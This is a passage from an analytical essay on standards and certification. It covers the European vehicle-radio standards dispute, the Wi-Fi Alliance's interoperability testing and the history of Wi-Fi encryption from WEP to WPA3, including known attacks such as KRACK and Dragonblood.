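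Some complaints concerned procedure and legal authority. The Council of the European Union's *Joint comments by Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain* (2019) said that the Commission had published its impact assessment on the same day as the rules, although the law required it beforehand. The three governments also complained that the Commission had refused to give national experts the full draft and had forbidden them to photograph the parts it showed on a screen. They questioned whether it could give itself emergency powers over the system, and whether it could favour one technology without new legislation. Agence Europe's *Council of EU's Legal Service has doubts about deployment* reported that the Council's lawyers also had doubts about the scope of the rules and their neutrality.

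The vote therefore doesn't show that 21 governments preferred C-V2X. Some may have objected mainly to the procedure. Governments also could not amend the text, so one that disliked part of it had to accept or reject the whole.

Europe still had no common rule on the short-range radio at the end of 2025. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a lack of harmonised progress and says the debate has moved from choosing one technology to letting both coexist. 5GAA is studying how the two could use neighbouring channels in the same band. The EU expected to start revising its rules for that band in 2026. Separate channels would protect both camps' investments, but a car with one type of radio still could not receive warnings from a car with the other.

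### Volkswagen goes first

Volkswagen made ITS-G5 standard equipment on the 2020 Golf without waiting for a rule, and extended it to its electric cars. By December 2025 it had built 2.3 million vehicles with the radio, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), a statement from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. That is more than 20 times the number of vehicle radios in use in the United States in 2020.

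Volkswagen has since become less committed to the radio. Its *A milestone for greater road safety* lists the radio as standard only on the ID.7 and as an option on eight other models, including the Golf. Microwave Journal reported around 2023 that a plan to equip every car in the Volkswagen group seemed to have stalled. The driver also has to switch the system on, and Volkswagen's figure counts vehicles built rather than vehicles with a working radio.

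The EU has roughly 250 million cars. If all 2.3 million Volkswagens were still on its roads with their radios switched on, they would make up about 0.9 percent of the total, and both cars would have their radios on in about one encounter in 12,000. If only half the drivers had switched them on, that would fall to one in 47,000. The odds are better where Volkswagens are common, but warnings between cars must still be rare. Even a company that had built a quarter of all the cars on the road, and had put a radio in every one, would cover only about 6 percent of encounters.

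Volkswagen's customers get more from roadside radios, whose warnings don't depend on other cars. The company that runs Germany's motorways has put radios on more than 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has equipped its whole motorway network. Sixteen member states and their road operators also worked with industry to make roadside messages consistent across borders. The EU paid €107 million towards that €199 million programme. So although Volkswagen was the only carmaker to deploy on this scale, it had help from public funding and road operators.

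Other carmakers have not followed in comparable numbers. In late 2025, ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) still called Europe "effectively a DSRC market", which in practice meant Volkswagen's radio. 5GAA's annual report lists BMW's new iX3 with a Qualcomm vehicle radio chipset, so the second-largest camp may be about to start fitting radios. If it chooses C-V2X, Europe will have the split that Toyota and Ford nearly produced in America.

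### Safety ratings as a substitute for a mandate

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, could give carmakers another reason to install the radio by rating equipped cars higher. The radio itself doesn't reward early adopters, but a carmaker could advertise a better rating as soon as its first equipped car goes on sale, even if few other cars have the radio.

So far there is little sign that the prospect of Euro NCAP points has sped up adoption in Europe. Around 2023, carmakers other than Volkswagen were waiting for Euro NCAP to settle how many points the radio would earn, and analysts at the research firm TechInsights expected adoption to grow from 2026. 5GAA now refers to timelines of 2029 and 2032, and says the ratings bodies need further validation and robust test methods for many of the warnings. The prospect of points may even have encouraged delay, because a carmaker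 that installs a radio before the test exists risks choosing one that doesn't qualify.

South Korea's ratings programme rewards vehicle radios without testing them. Since February 2025 it has given a car one extra point, in a category worth up to 100, if the maker declares that the car has a radio. One point is unlikely to persuade many carmakers to install one.

### China chooses early

China adopted C-V2X as its national technology from the start and reserved the 5.905 to 5.925 gigahertz band for it. Thirteen carmakers published deployment plans together in 2019, and SAIC-GM launched the first Chinese production car with the radio, a Buick, in December 2020. Chinese carmakers knew which standard the government had chosen and that Wi-Fi would not take the spectrum.

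The government also backed roadside infrastructure. 5GAA's *V2X State of Play in China II* (2025) counts seven national pilot areas, 17 demonstration areas and 16 cities that combined smart infrastructure with connected cars. In January 2024 five ministries began a larger programme to link vehicles, roadside equipment and computing centres. They approved 20 cities for the programme, which runs until 2026. A Chinese industry roadmap, *智能网联汽车网络技术路线图* (2025), reports more than 11,000 roadside units in over 30 cities and on several motorways.

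Counting equipped cars is harder because 5GAA uses "C-V2X" for both direct radio between cars and ordinary connections through a mobile network. GSMA's *Outlook on China 5G Automotive Application* (2025) quotes a Chinese industry alliance as saying that C-V2X penetration exceeded 80 percent of passenger cars in 2024. That figure almost certainly includes cars with any mobile connection, since the industry roadmap gives a similar figure for all connected cars. Estimates for direct radio alone are far lower.

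| Year | Share of new cars with direct C-V2X | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.2%, about 500,000 cars | Estimate, ResearchInChina |
| 2025 | About 4% | Estimate, TechInsights |
| 2025 | 50% | Industry target set in 2021 |
| 2028 | Above 8% | Forecast, ResearchInChina |
| 2030 | 30% | Target in the 2025 industry roadmap |
| 2030 | About 25% | Forecast, TechInsights |

The 2024 estimate comes from ResearchInChina's *Vehicle-road-cloud Integration and C-V2X Industry Research Report, 2025* (2025) and the 2025 estimate from TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026). Their counting methods may differ, so the apparent doubling is uncertain, but 4 percent is clearly far below the old target of 50 percent. TechInsights' forecast for 2030 depends on the government tightening its requirements, especially for highly automated cars. Its earlier forecast, from about 2023, was 60 percent.

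One reason, according to the industry roadmap, is that carmakers commonly watch each other and hope that someone else will deploy first. Few cars have the radio and roadside coverage is thin, so owners notice little benefit, and nobody has found a sustainable way to pay for maintaining the roadside units. China's car ratings programme added tests of C-V2X warnings in its 2024 edition, but any effect has been too small to overcome these problems.

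Choosing the radio did not make the cars fully compatible either. The roadmap reports a low success rate when cars of different brands exchange messages. Companies built separate systems for the digital certificates that prove a message is genuine. Not all of these systems accept each other's certificates, so two cars with identical radios can still be unable to use each other's warnings. China published its first national standard for direct C-V2X only in 2025, and compliance is voluntary.

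### Comparing the three regions

China's experience weakens the idea that the standards war was the main obstacle in America. The Chinese government chose a radio early, reserved the spectrum and supported years of trials, yet carmakers still waited for one another. These policies probably helped. China now puts the radio in 4 percent of the more than 20 million cars sold there each year, or close to a million, and ABI Research estimates that this has taken it past Europe. But the radio is still far from common enough for most drivers to benefit.

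Surprisingly, Volkswagen, with help from road operators, did nearly as well as a national programme when measured by the share of new cars equipped. Europeans buy roughly 12 million new cars a year, so 2.3 million equipped vehicles in six years comes to about 3 percent of sales. The company was large enough to put millions of radios on the road by itself, but it could not make its rivals join.

The EU's mandate for eCall, a device that contacts the emergency services after a crash, suggests how widely a mandate can spread a technology. It has applied to new car models since 2018. 5GAA cites a Commission study that found up to 66.8 million vehicles with the older version of eCall, almost 30 times the number of Volkswagens with ITS-G5. This comparison overstates what mandates can do, because eCall uses the existing phone network and is useful even if no other car has it. The main risk of a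 mandate is also visible here, since those 66.8 million vehicles rely on 2G and 3G networks that operators are now closing. Opponents of the 2019 proposal feared being tied to ageing technology in this way.

Three regions are too few to separate the effect of policy from their other differences, such as carmakers, roads and public spending. The regions also did not decide independently. GSMA cited American and Chinese plans to argue its case in Brussels, and many of the same companies sell cars in all three markets. Most importantly, none of the three has required the radio in every new car, so the comparison shows how little happened without a mandate but not how well one would work. India may provide that evidence, since its transport ministry has announced a mandate for communication between vehicles, but the detailed rules are still to come.

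## How Wi-Fi certification made rival products work together

Chinese cars of different brands often fail to exchange messages even though their radios follow the same design. Makers of wireless computer networks had similar trouble in the late 1990s. IEEE had published a standard for these networks, 802.11, but IEEE did not test products, and two devices that followed the standard could still fail to connect. In 1999 six companies set up a separate organisation to test products and license a trademark, Wi-Fi, for those that passed.

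### Why following the standard was not enough

IEEE's committee could not agree on how 802.11 radios should transmit. With frequency hopping, the sender and receiver switch channels together in a set pattern. With direct sequence, the sender multiplies each bit by a rapid code, much as a CDMA phone does. *Unlicensed Innovation* (Lemstra and Hayes, 2008) recounts that neither method won the required 75 percent of the vote, so the committee put both into the standard, which IEEE approved in 1997. ETSI ended its 3G deadlock the same way a year later. Because 802.11 included both methods, a frequency-hopping laptop card and a direct-sequence access point (the box that links wireless devices to a wired network) could both comply with the standard but be unable to communicate.

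Even two products that used the same method could fail to connect. The standard ran to more than 400 pages, and EE World notes that companies interpreted it differently. It also did not define how to test products for compatibility, according to Nokia's *Confessions of a Wi-Fi pioneer*.

The next version, 802.11b, used only direct sequence. At 11 megabits per second, it was slightly faster than most wired office networks of the time, so companies expected it to sell and fought over whose design IEEE would choose. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Abramowitz* (2015) describes a crucial meeting in the Netherlands in May 1998. Abramowitz ran wireless marketing at 3Com, a large maker of network equipment that planned to use chips from Harris Semiconductor. The committee voted in rounds, dropping the least popular proposal each time. It eliminated Lucent, probably the market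 leader, in the second-to-last round. In the final round, Microlor, a small company, beat Harris.

Abramowitz complained that Lucent's engineers had voted as a bloc, although IEEE members are supposed to vote as individuals. He had no proof, but the recess to consider his complaint left no time for another vote. Harris, Lucent and Microlor then combined their ideas in a design that Harris could build with an easy change to its chips. The committee approved it by a large majority at the next meeting.

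### Six companies create a trademark

3Com had arranged to sell equipment that Symbol Technologies would build around Harris's chips. Symbol had previously favoured frequency hopping, and 3Com wanted to be sure that Symbol was committed to the new standard, 802.11b. The three companies signed letters agreeing to form an organisation that would test 802.11b products. They then invited Lucent and Aironet, the two strongest companies in the market, to join, and Nokia became the sixth member. The organisation was called the Wireless Ethernet Compatibility Alliance and was founded in August 1999, according to WECA (1999). It renamed itself the Wi-Fi Alliance in 2002.

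Phil Belanger of Aironet, WECA's first chairman, recalls in the Wi-Fi Alliance's *From niche to mainstream* (2024) that the founders were a little nervous about working with competitors and had to make sure everything was fair. On 15 September 1999 WECA announced that it had chosen an outside laboratory, the Silicon Valley Networking Lab in San Jose. This helped because no company had to submit its product to a rival's engineers. WECA also announced the Wi-Fi name and eleven new members, including Apple, Dell and Compaq.

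The founders needed a name they could control. Abramowitz told the Computer History Museum that nobody could trademark "wireless Ethernet", so any company could have printed it on a box, whether or not its product had passed a test. 3Com advanced about $30,000 to Interbrand, a branding company, which suggested "Wi-Fi".

The programme opened in March 2000. Bekker's *WECA Issues First Round of Wi-Fi Certification* lists the first certified products, which came from 3Com, Cisco, Compaq, Enterasys, Lucent, Symbol and Zoom. Cisco's were Aironet products, because Cisco had bought Aironet a few months earlier.

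### What the test involves

The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020) describes how products are certified. A member company applies to the Alliance, chooses an authorised laboratory and sends it two samples of the product. The laboratory follows the Alliance's test plan and uses a test bed, which is a set of devices that the Alliance has selected and configured. The company's engineers may watch, but may not change the product once testing has begun.

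The laboratory checks, for example, that the product can join a network and transfer data fast enough. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Certification Overview* (2020), the product must work with every device in the test bed, and the laboratory must test all of the product's Wi-Fi features, including encryption. The laboratory reports a pass or fail for each test. Alliance staff review the results and the company's membership, then issue a certificate that lets the company use the trademark on the product and its packaging.

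Using a test bed greatly reduces the number of tests needed. By January 2002 WECA had certified 232 products. Testing every pair would have taken 232 × 231 ÷ 2 = 26,796 tests, while testing each product against a test bed of ten devices would take 2,320. But two products that both work with the test bed may still not work with each other. The Alliance's certificate nevertheless states that a product will work with other certified ones, which is slightly more than the laboratory has checked.

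Wi-Fi certification mainly tests whether products work together, with only limited checks of conformance to the written standard. This suits a long standard with ambiguous passages. When two companies read a sentence differently, a conformance tester has to decide which of them is right. In the Wi-Fi test, a company whose product cannot connect to the test bed has to change the product, so in practice the reading used by the test-bed devices prevails. This gives a company with its own device in the test bed an advantage over one that read the sentence differently.

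### Fees and failures

Companies pay the Alliance for membership and the laboratory for testing. Around 2004, membership cost $25,000 a year and tests started at about $5,000 per product, according to Internet News' *The Testing Before the Test*. A company with one simple product would have paid about $30,000 in its first year, or $3 a unit if it sold 10,000.

In those years 25 to 30 percent of products failed their first test. The maker could fix the product and try again as often as it liked, but it paid for each attempt and went to the back of the queue. Internet News' *Summer School for Product Failures* reported a wait of a week to a month, and a delay could be expensive in a market with thin profit margins. The Alliance kept the names of failed products confidential because publishing them would have hurt sales. A company could sell an uncertified product as compatible with 802.11b,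 as long as it did not use the Wi-Fi logo.

Products did not fail less often as engineers gained experience. In 2020 the Wi-Fi Alliance told members that half of all products needed a second round of testing. Its sample timetable runs from 6 January to 27 February, with about a week for each round and two weeks between them for repairs.

The laboratories compete for the business of the companies they test, and those companies' membership fees help to fund the Alliance. That could encourage lenient testing, as Lerner and Tirole's model suggests, but two things limited this risk. Every laboratory used the same test plan and the Alliance made the final decision, so a company gained little by looking for a lenient laboratory. More importantly, a customer who bought two certified products that failed to connect would quickly notice and think less of the trademark, which every other member also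 used. Members therefore had a reason to want their rivals' products tested properly.

Checks after certification are lighter. A certificate lasts for the life of the product, and the Alliance relies on the maker to report important changes and have the product tested again. A company can also certify a new model without any testing if it has the same Wi-Fi components as a certified one. RCR Wireless News describes a newer scheme that lets members who make limited changes to Wi-Fi components run the tests themselves.

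### Growth, and how much of it the trademark explains

WECA had 17 members in September 1999 and 140 by January 2002, when 61 of them had certified products, according to Internet News' *Look For The Wi-Fi Label* (2002). The number of certified products passed 1,250 around 2004, and Datamation reported about 3,500 in June 2007. Fast Company (2024) put the membership at more than 900.

Some buyers relied on the Wi-Fi logo. The network director of Cornell University's business school told eWeek in 2002 that he advised people not to buy wireless cards without it, and not to expect much help if they did.

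The growth figures do not show how many sales the logo caused, because other things changed at about the same time. Abramowitz estimates that the industry sold about a million wireless network devices in 1999 and five million in 2000. But 802.11b was also several times faster than the products it replaced, and chips were getting cheaper. Apple put Lucent's technology into the iBook laptop in 1999, before WECA had certified anything. Angela Champness, who worked for Lucent, recalls that after that, every other computer maker she had been talking to wanted the technology too.

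Wi-Fi also had an easier start than vehicle radio. A family that bought one access point and one laptop card could use them the same day, even if none of the neighbours had Wi-Fi. They could avoid compatibility problems by buying both from the same company. The logo became useful when the family wanted to add a laptop from another maker or connect in a café.

### Two rivals that lost

The Wireless LAN Interoperability Forum, founded in 1996, was certifying wireless products before WECA existed. It had certified more than 40 that used OpenAir, a frequency-hopping design from the company Proxim. In April 1999, four months before WECA was founded, the forum also adopted tests for 802.11 and chose an independent laboratory to run them. Its *Wireless LAN Interoperability Forum Establishes Industry’s First IEEE 802.11 Standard Interoperability Certification* (1999) lists 22 members, including IBM,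 Motorola and Hewlett-Packard.

WECA tested a single fast design, whereas the Forum was certifying the original 802.11, which was slow and came in incompatible versions. WECA's six founders, none of which was on the Forum's list, included the companies with the strongest positions in the market. By September, Intermec had joined WECA too, even though one of its employees chaired the Forum. The Forum also had test plans, an independent laboratory and well-known members, so these cannot explain WECA's success.

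HomeRF was a more serious competitor. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft developed it for homes, building on Proxim's technology, and more than 80 other companies backed it. It used frequency hopping at 1.6 megabits per second and could carry phone calls as well as data. According to a market report cited by Internet News, HomeRF made up about 45 percent of the wireless network devices sold in 2000, apparently counting only those for homes, and about 30 percent in 2001. The HomeRF group disbanded in 2003.

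In *How Wi-Fi Almost Didn't Happen*, an essay reprinted by MacSurfer, Abramowitz attributes Wi-Fi's victory to preparation and timing. Once WECA promised that certified products would work together, chip and computer makers could invest with some confidence, and Intel and Microsoft switched their support to Wi-Fi. Abramowitz conceived WECA, so he has a reason to emphasise its role. By his own account, HomeRF products already worked with each other and cost less. Certification therefore removed a weakness of 802.11 but did not give it an advantage over HomeRF.

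Speed and the business market probably explain more. HomeRF planned a version that would run at up to 10 megabits per second, but it first had to ask the FCC to allow wider channels. Meanwhile, companies were installing Wi-Fi in their offices, which accounted for 86 percent of Wi-Fi devices in 2000. Those sales brought down the price of Wi-Fi chips and reduced HomeRF's cost advantage. Someone who used a Wi-Fi laptop at work could also use it at home, but would have needed a second radio for a HomeRF network.

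### Disagreements over 802.11a

IEEE wrote the standard, while WECA decided which parts of it to test, wrote the tests and marketed the results. At first, only WECA's founding companies could vote on its decisions, so it could act faster than IEEE, but those companies could also use it to protect their own products.

This became a problem with 802.11a, a version that ran at up to 54 megabits per second on a different frequency band. An 802.11a radio could not communicate with an 802.11b one, so a single Wi-Fi logo for both would have misled buyers. In November 2001 WECA said that 802.11a products would carry a separate name, Wi-Fi5. *WECA Wrestles With Wi-Fi* (Nobel, 2002) reports that WECA was reconsidering this by the following April. Its members were quarrelling over at least four competing plans, and a customer said that several makers had held back finished products to wait for a decision.

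Some members may have welcomed the delay. Rich Redelfs, who had left 3Com for the chip maker Atheros, later interviewed Abramowitz for the museum and recalled that companies without their own 802.11a product had stalled. The Alliance wanted chips from at least two makers before it would certify anything. This was sensible because a test in which every device has the same chip reveals little about compatibility, but it meant that Atheros, which was ready first, had to wait for a competitor.

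Atheros could have formed its own alliance, as companies had often done for new wired networks. The board worried about this, according to Abramowitz, and Atheros decided to stay. The Alliance eventually used one logo that showed which versions a product supported. Redelfs and Abramowitz remember that it never certified a product that worked only with 802.11a, so every certified device could connect to the large amount of 802.11b equipment already in use.

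### Certifying a draft of 802.11n

The next major version, 802.11n, created the opposite problem, because companies began selling faster products while IEEE was still arguing about the standard's design. Netgear had two product lines with chips from different suppliers, and at first the two did not work with each other.

The Alliance had always waited for IEEE to approve a standard before testing products against it, and it initially said it would do the same for 802.11n. In August 2006, under pressure from members already selling pre-standard 802.11n products, it decided to certify products in two phases, first against a draft and later against the final standard. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2006) explained that IEEE did not expect to finish before early 2008, while analysts expected companies to ship tens of millions of pre-standard devices in 2007.

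Testing against the second draft of 802.11n began in June 2007. Rash (2007), in *WiFi Alliance Announces 802.11n Draft-Certified Products*, reported that owners should be able to upgrade their products to the final version, but that the Alliance did not guarantee it. The IEEE's schedule kept slipping, and final approval was not due until September 2009, more than two years after the first certificates.

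In July 2009 the Wi-Fi Alliance (2009) announced that its basic requirements would stay the same and that more than 600 products certified to the draft would remain compatible. This was partly because the draft was already fairly stable in 2007, but the certificates themselves probably also made big changes less likely. Many IEEE members worked for companies with certified products on sale, and an incompatible final standard would have left their customers with outdated equipment. A body that tests products against a draft can therefore influence the final standard. Early certification also makes it harder to fix a serious flaw in the draft.

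### The ultra-wideband deadlock

IEEE had much less success with ultra-wideband, a technology for sending large amounts of data, such as high-definition video, over short distances. Its 802.15.3a group started work around the beginning of 2003 and aimed to finish in 2005. The WiMedia Alliance, led by Intel, supported a design that split the signal among many narrow carriers, while the rival UWB Forum, led by the chip maker Freescale, supported direct sequence.

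Neither design could win 75 percent of the vote. Heile, who chaired the parent working group, told IEEE staff in an email that the process was in "total deadlock" (*Re*, 2006). Heile wrote that one alliance was willing to work on a joint proposal, while the other refused and had enough votes to block progress, but did not say which was which. On 19 January 2006, 94.7 percent voted to disband the group and let the two designs compete in the market. Products built to one design could not communicate with products built to the other.

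At the same meeting in Hawaii, the rival camps in 802.11n agreed unanimously on a compromise draft. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) covers both decisions. The UWB and Wi-Fi groups worked under the same parent committee, and Intel led a major camp in each, so neither IEEE's procedures nor Intel's general attitude to compromise can explain the different results.

A camp that left IEEE had more to lose in 802.11n than in ultra-wideband. In October 2005 Intel and its 802.11n partners formed a consortium and suggested that it might replace IEEE's work. The Wi-Fi Alliance made clear that it would not take part in the consortium's efforts outside 802.11, so the members would have had to sell their products without a trademark that buyers already looked for. The ultra-wideband camps had no shared trademark and hardly any customers to lose. Each had its own alliance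 to promote its design, and WiMedia had already persuaded another standards body, ECMA, to adopt its version.

Patents may also have contributed to the failure, which Microwave Journal blamed on intellectual property. According to minutes from IEEE (2004), nobody replied when the chair of a March 2004 meeting asked whether anyone could promise to license their patents on reasonable terms. Silence at one meeting is weak evidence, since the companies may have been waiting to see which design won.

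How hard it was to compromise probably mattered at least as much as the Wi-Fi trademark. IEEE's members had settled their fight over 802.11b in 1998, before the trademark existed, with a design that Harris could build with an easy change to its chips. The 802.11n camps likewise found a way to combine their ideas in one draft. In ultra-wideband, Pulse~LINK proposed a way to support both radio designs, but neither camp accepted it. Putting both designs into the standard without making them work together would have repeated the mistake of the original 802.11.

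## What Wi-Fi certification did for security

Most buyers of wireless equipment cannot easily tell whether its encryption is good. The Wi-Fi trademark originally signified that products were compatible. Since 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance has also used it to enforce security by refusing to certify new products that lack a required encryption scheme. Makers complied, but the certification laboratories tested whether a product had the required encryption, not whether an attacker could break it. Weak encryption also stayed in use long after the Alliance had replaced it.

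### Why WEP failed

The original 802.11 standard included an encryption scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), meant to make a radio link about as private as a cable. WEP turns a secret key into a keystream, a long sequence of random-looking bits, and flips the message bits that line up with a 1 in the keystream. The receiver has the same key, so it can generate the same keystream and flip those bits back.

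This is safe only if the sender never uses the same keystream twice. Suppose a laptop encrypts two short messages with the keystream 0110.

| | Message | Keystream | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First message** | 1010 | 0110 | 1100 |
| **Second message** | 0011 | 0110 | 0101 |

An eavesdropper who knows the first message can compare 1010 with 1100, work out the keystream and read the second message. It is often easy to guess one message, because network traffic is full of standard text such as login prompts. The eavesdropper can also email the victim and wait for the text of that email to cross the radio link.

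WEP's designers knew about this danger, so they varied the keystream by combining the secret key with a number that changed with each packet of data. But the number was only 24 bits long, which allows about 16.8 million values. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner (2001), in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, calculated that a busy access point would use them all in less than half a day. A device that picked its numbers at random would probably repeat one within about 5,000 packets, or a few minutes. Some makers advertised longer secret keys, but these did not help because the number was still 24 bits long. The standard fixed that length, so, as Borisov and colleagues wrote, "no compliant implementation can avoid" the flaw.

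An interoperability test could not have exposed WEP's weakness. Two WEP products would pass if they read each other's messages correctly, even though an eavesdropper could read those messages too.

### From WPA to WPA3

IEEE was already working on a replacement, 802.11i. In late 2002 the Alliance's chairman, Dennis Eaton, told InternetNews (*WPA*) that it was about a year away, which was "a little too long". The Alliance therefore took the parts of the draft that were ready and would run on existing equipment, and certified them under the name Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). The chairman of IEEE's working group endorsed the plan in the Wi-Fi Alliance announcement. IEEE did not finish 802.11i until July 2004.

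WPA kept WEP's cipher because older hardware could not run a stronger one, but its encryption method, TKIP, made a new key for every packet using a 48-bit counter. An access point that used up WEP's 24-bit numbers in half a day would need more than 20,000 years to use up that counter. TKIP also added a better check against tampering.

WPA2 implemented all of 802.11i, including the much stronger AES cipher, which often needed new hardware. WPA3 changed how a device proves it has the network's password, so that an attacker can no longer record one connection and then test millions of passwords against the recording.

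| | Introduced | Compulsory for new certifications |
|---|---|---|
| **WPA** | April 2003 | September 2003 |
| **WPA2** | September 2004 | March 2006 |
| **WPA3** | June 2018 | July 2020 |

Each scheme was optional at first, so early adoption gives some idea of what makers would have done without a rule. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *WPA2 Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Products* (2006), nearly 600 products had WPA2 certification before the deadline. The total number of all Wi-Fi certified products rose from just over 1,000 in early 2004 to more than 2,500 in March 2006. If the pace was steady, roughly half of the products certified while WPA2 was optional had it. Demand was strong, but many makers would probably have left WPA2 out for longer if the Alliance had not required it.

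### Why companies accepted the rules

By 2003, a manufacturer that lost the Wi-Fi logo could expect to lose customers. In *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security*, the technology chief of Legal Services for New York City told eWeek that he used the Wi-Fi sticker to check for WPA and screen out products faster.

The rules also applied to every member from the same date. In May 2019, the testing company Bureau Veritas gave its clients 13 months' notice of the WPA3 deadline in *Wi-Fi Alliance announces that WPA3 certification will become mandatory*. A maker that spent money on WPA3 knew that no rival could get a new product certified without it. In the two-firm testing game, this requirement works like a penalty for skipping the test. The penalty is hard to escape because a laboratory can easily see whether a feature is missing.

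The Alliance also kept the cost down. Many existing products could run WPA after a software update, and makers did not have to update those they had already sold. The testing company DEKRA told clients in *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED WPA3 Will Be Mandatory from July, 2020* that products with an existing certificate were exempt from the WPA3 requirement.

A certification mark that companies already need can therefore include a safety requirement. Wi-Fi was a fairly easy case, though, because makers had commercial reasons to fix WEP. A marketing director at Texas Instruments told InternetNews that security was "the biggest roadblock to adoption". The owner of a badly protected network bears much of the loss from a break-in, so at least some buyers would pay for protection. A rule that protected only people other than the buyer would have had less support from customers, and members might have resisted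 it more.

### WAPI and the trade dispute with China

China tried to solve the same problem with a national standard. In 2003 it adopted its own wireless security scheme, WAPI, and planned to require it in equipment sold in the country. Only eleven Chinese companies had access to the full specification, so a foreign maker would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, to sell wireless products in China.

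The United States objected, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. It then sought international approval for WAPI, but ISO rejected the proposal in 2006. China resubmitted it in 2010 and withdrew it in 2011.

China most likely wanted both better security and an advantage for its own manufacturers. Its complaint about WEP was sound, and it had some reason to be wary of relying on foreign encryption, since Borisov and colleagues note that American export restrictions had limited WEP's original key to 40 bits. But neither concern explains why only eleven Chinese companies could have the specification, and restricting it also made the security harder for outsiders to check.

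The Alliance required the same of every member, while the Chinese rule would have let some companies control their rivals' access to a large market. Reserving spectrum for GSM had a similar effect because it made Motorola's patents more valuable. A security mandate is a particularly easy way to favor some companies, because a government can justify secrecy as part of the protection.

### What the tests missed

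In October 2017 researchers published KRACK, an attack on WPA2. When a device joins a network, it agrees on a new key with the access point. An attacker within radio range could make the device install the same key again, which reset its packet counter and made it reuse keystream, the same mistake that had broken WEP's encryption. The flaw was in the specification, and the University of Tartu's *Security of wireless networks* explains that every correct implementation was therefore vulnerable. The Alliance had required WPA2 for more than eleven years, and its laboratories could have tested every product perfectly without finding the flaw.

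Manufacturers could fix KRACK with a software update, but Freudenreich (2020) warned that many older devices might never get one. An unpatched phone kept the certificate it had received before anyone knew about the attack.

WPA3 also had a serious weakness, which researchers disclosed in 2019 under the name Dragonblood. To start a connection, a device converted the password into a mathematical value by trying one candidate after another until it found a valid one. The number of attempts depended on the password and the addresses of the two devices. In some configurations, an attacker could learn something about the password by timing the access point's replies. In slides by Vanhoef (2023), one demonstration identified a password from a large leaked list using about 1,300 measurements, or about 75 for each of roughly 17 addresses. WPA3's elliptic-curve version always ran 40 rounds to hide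 the number of attempts, but it could still leak some information.

The Alliance made a safer conversion method compulsory for newly certified products but kept the name WPA3. Vanhoef points out that a buyer therefore can't easily tell whether a WPA3 product has the fix. As an extra protection, WPA3 also requires devices to protect the management messages that control a connection, partly to stop attackers from forcing users off a network. But Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef (2022), in *On the Robustness of Wi-Fi Deauthentication Countermeasures*, found ways to disconnect users anyway.

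A test plan can check only for weaknesses that its writers know about, so the laboratories could miss flaws without being careless. An attacker needs only one weakness that the plan missed. Tests of AI models have the same gap. Orr and Derham (2020), two engineers who presented the Alliance's plans in *Wi-Fi Security Roadmap and WPA3 Updates*, described its security work as typically "a reactive approach (something was broken and then we fixed it)".

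Some gaps arose because the Alliance left security features optional. When WPA3 launched, Vanhoef (2018), one of the researchers who had discovered KRACK, complained that only one of the four announced features was compulsory. The optional ones included encryption for open networks, such as those in cafés. Vanhoef told iTnews, in *Wi-fi certification program dials down security requirements*, that makers would probably add the one required feature, label the product WPA3 "and be done with it". The Alliance added requirements in 2019 and 2020, which partly answers the complaint, but encryption for open networks remained optional on the older frequency bands.

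The Alliance even certified a feature that weakened security. Wi-Fi Protected Setup, introduced in 2006, lets people connect a printer or phone with a short PIN instead of a long password. In 2011 researchers showed that an attacker could find the PIN by trying the possible combinations. Fifteen years later, Kaspersky's *Wardriving assessment across Mexico* reported that 45 percent of the access points surveyed in three cities still advertised the feature, including about half of the networks with WPA2 or WPA3. Some of them may not accept a PIN in a way that an attacker could exploit, but a certificate for strong encryption does not guarantee that the whole product is secure.

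### Why old encryption lasted

The Alliance can set rules for new products but can't make anyone replace an old router. *Practical Side-Channel Attacks against WPA-TKIP* (Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef, 2019) reports a December 2018 survey of 23,926 encrypted networks in Boston, Leipzig and Hasselt, Belgium. Of these, 44.8 percent still supported TKIP, the stopgap from 2003. An earlier survey had found 57.5 percent in April 2016, though differences between the places surveyed may explain some of the decline. TKIP was no longer safe, because the paper shows that an attacker could recover one of its keys in one to four minutes and then decrypt traffic or insert their own.

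WEP has almost disappeared from ordinary networks but is still used on some industrial ones. Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In Numeris Veritas*, examined 1,087 industrial networks in a public database and found WEP on 6.3 percent, the original WPA on 5.8 percent and WPA3 on 1.9 percent. They identified the networks by names such as "SCADA" and "Siemens" and included records from as far back as 2020, so the sample is neither random nor fully up to date. WPA3 is rare elsewhere too. In the Mexican survey, Kaspersky (2026) found it on 2.9 percent of networks, nearly six years after it became compulsory for new products. More than 95 percent of those networks used the oldest Wi-Fi frequency band, which may make the figure lower than in a broader sample.

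Weak encryption persists partly because of old routers. It also persists on new equipment, because the Wi-Fi trademark is a promise that new products will work with earlier ones in the same band. Many access points could use both TKIP and the newer AES encryption. On such a network, the access point uses TKIP to encrypt messages meant for every device, so that the oldest can read them. A new laptop must therefore accept TKIP for these shared messages, even if it uses AES for everything else.

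WPA3 has a similar problem. To let older devices connect, an access point can run in a transition mode that accepts WPA2 and WPA3 with the same password. An attacker can record a WPA2 connection, guess the password offline and then join the network. Orr and Derham explain that knowing the password does not let the attacker decrypt other people's WPA3 sessions, so newer devices still gain some protection. They advise anyone who needs more to put WPA2 and WPA3 devices on separate networks.

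IEEE was just as reluctant to end support for old devices. In July 2017 its members agreed unanimously that the standard should drop TKIP or at least mark it as obsolete. Ten months later they voted to keep both TKIP and WEP, partly because products using TKIP were still on the market.

The Alliance could be much stricter when Wi-Fi expanded into the 6-gigahertz band, because no older Wi-Fi equipment used it. Certified products in that band must use WPA3 with the safer password method, or an encrypted alternative for networks without passwords. The Alliance forbids WPA2, unencrypted networks and the transition modes there. A router that follows these rules at 6 gigahertz can still offer WPA2 on its older bands.

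## Protocols that connect AI agents

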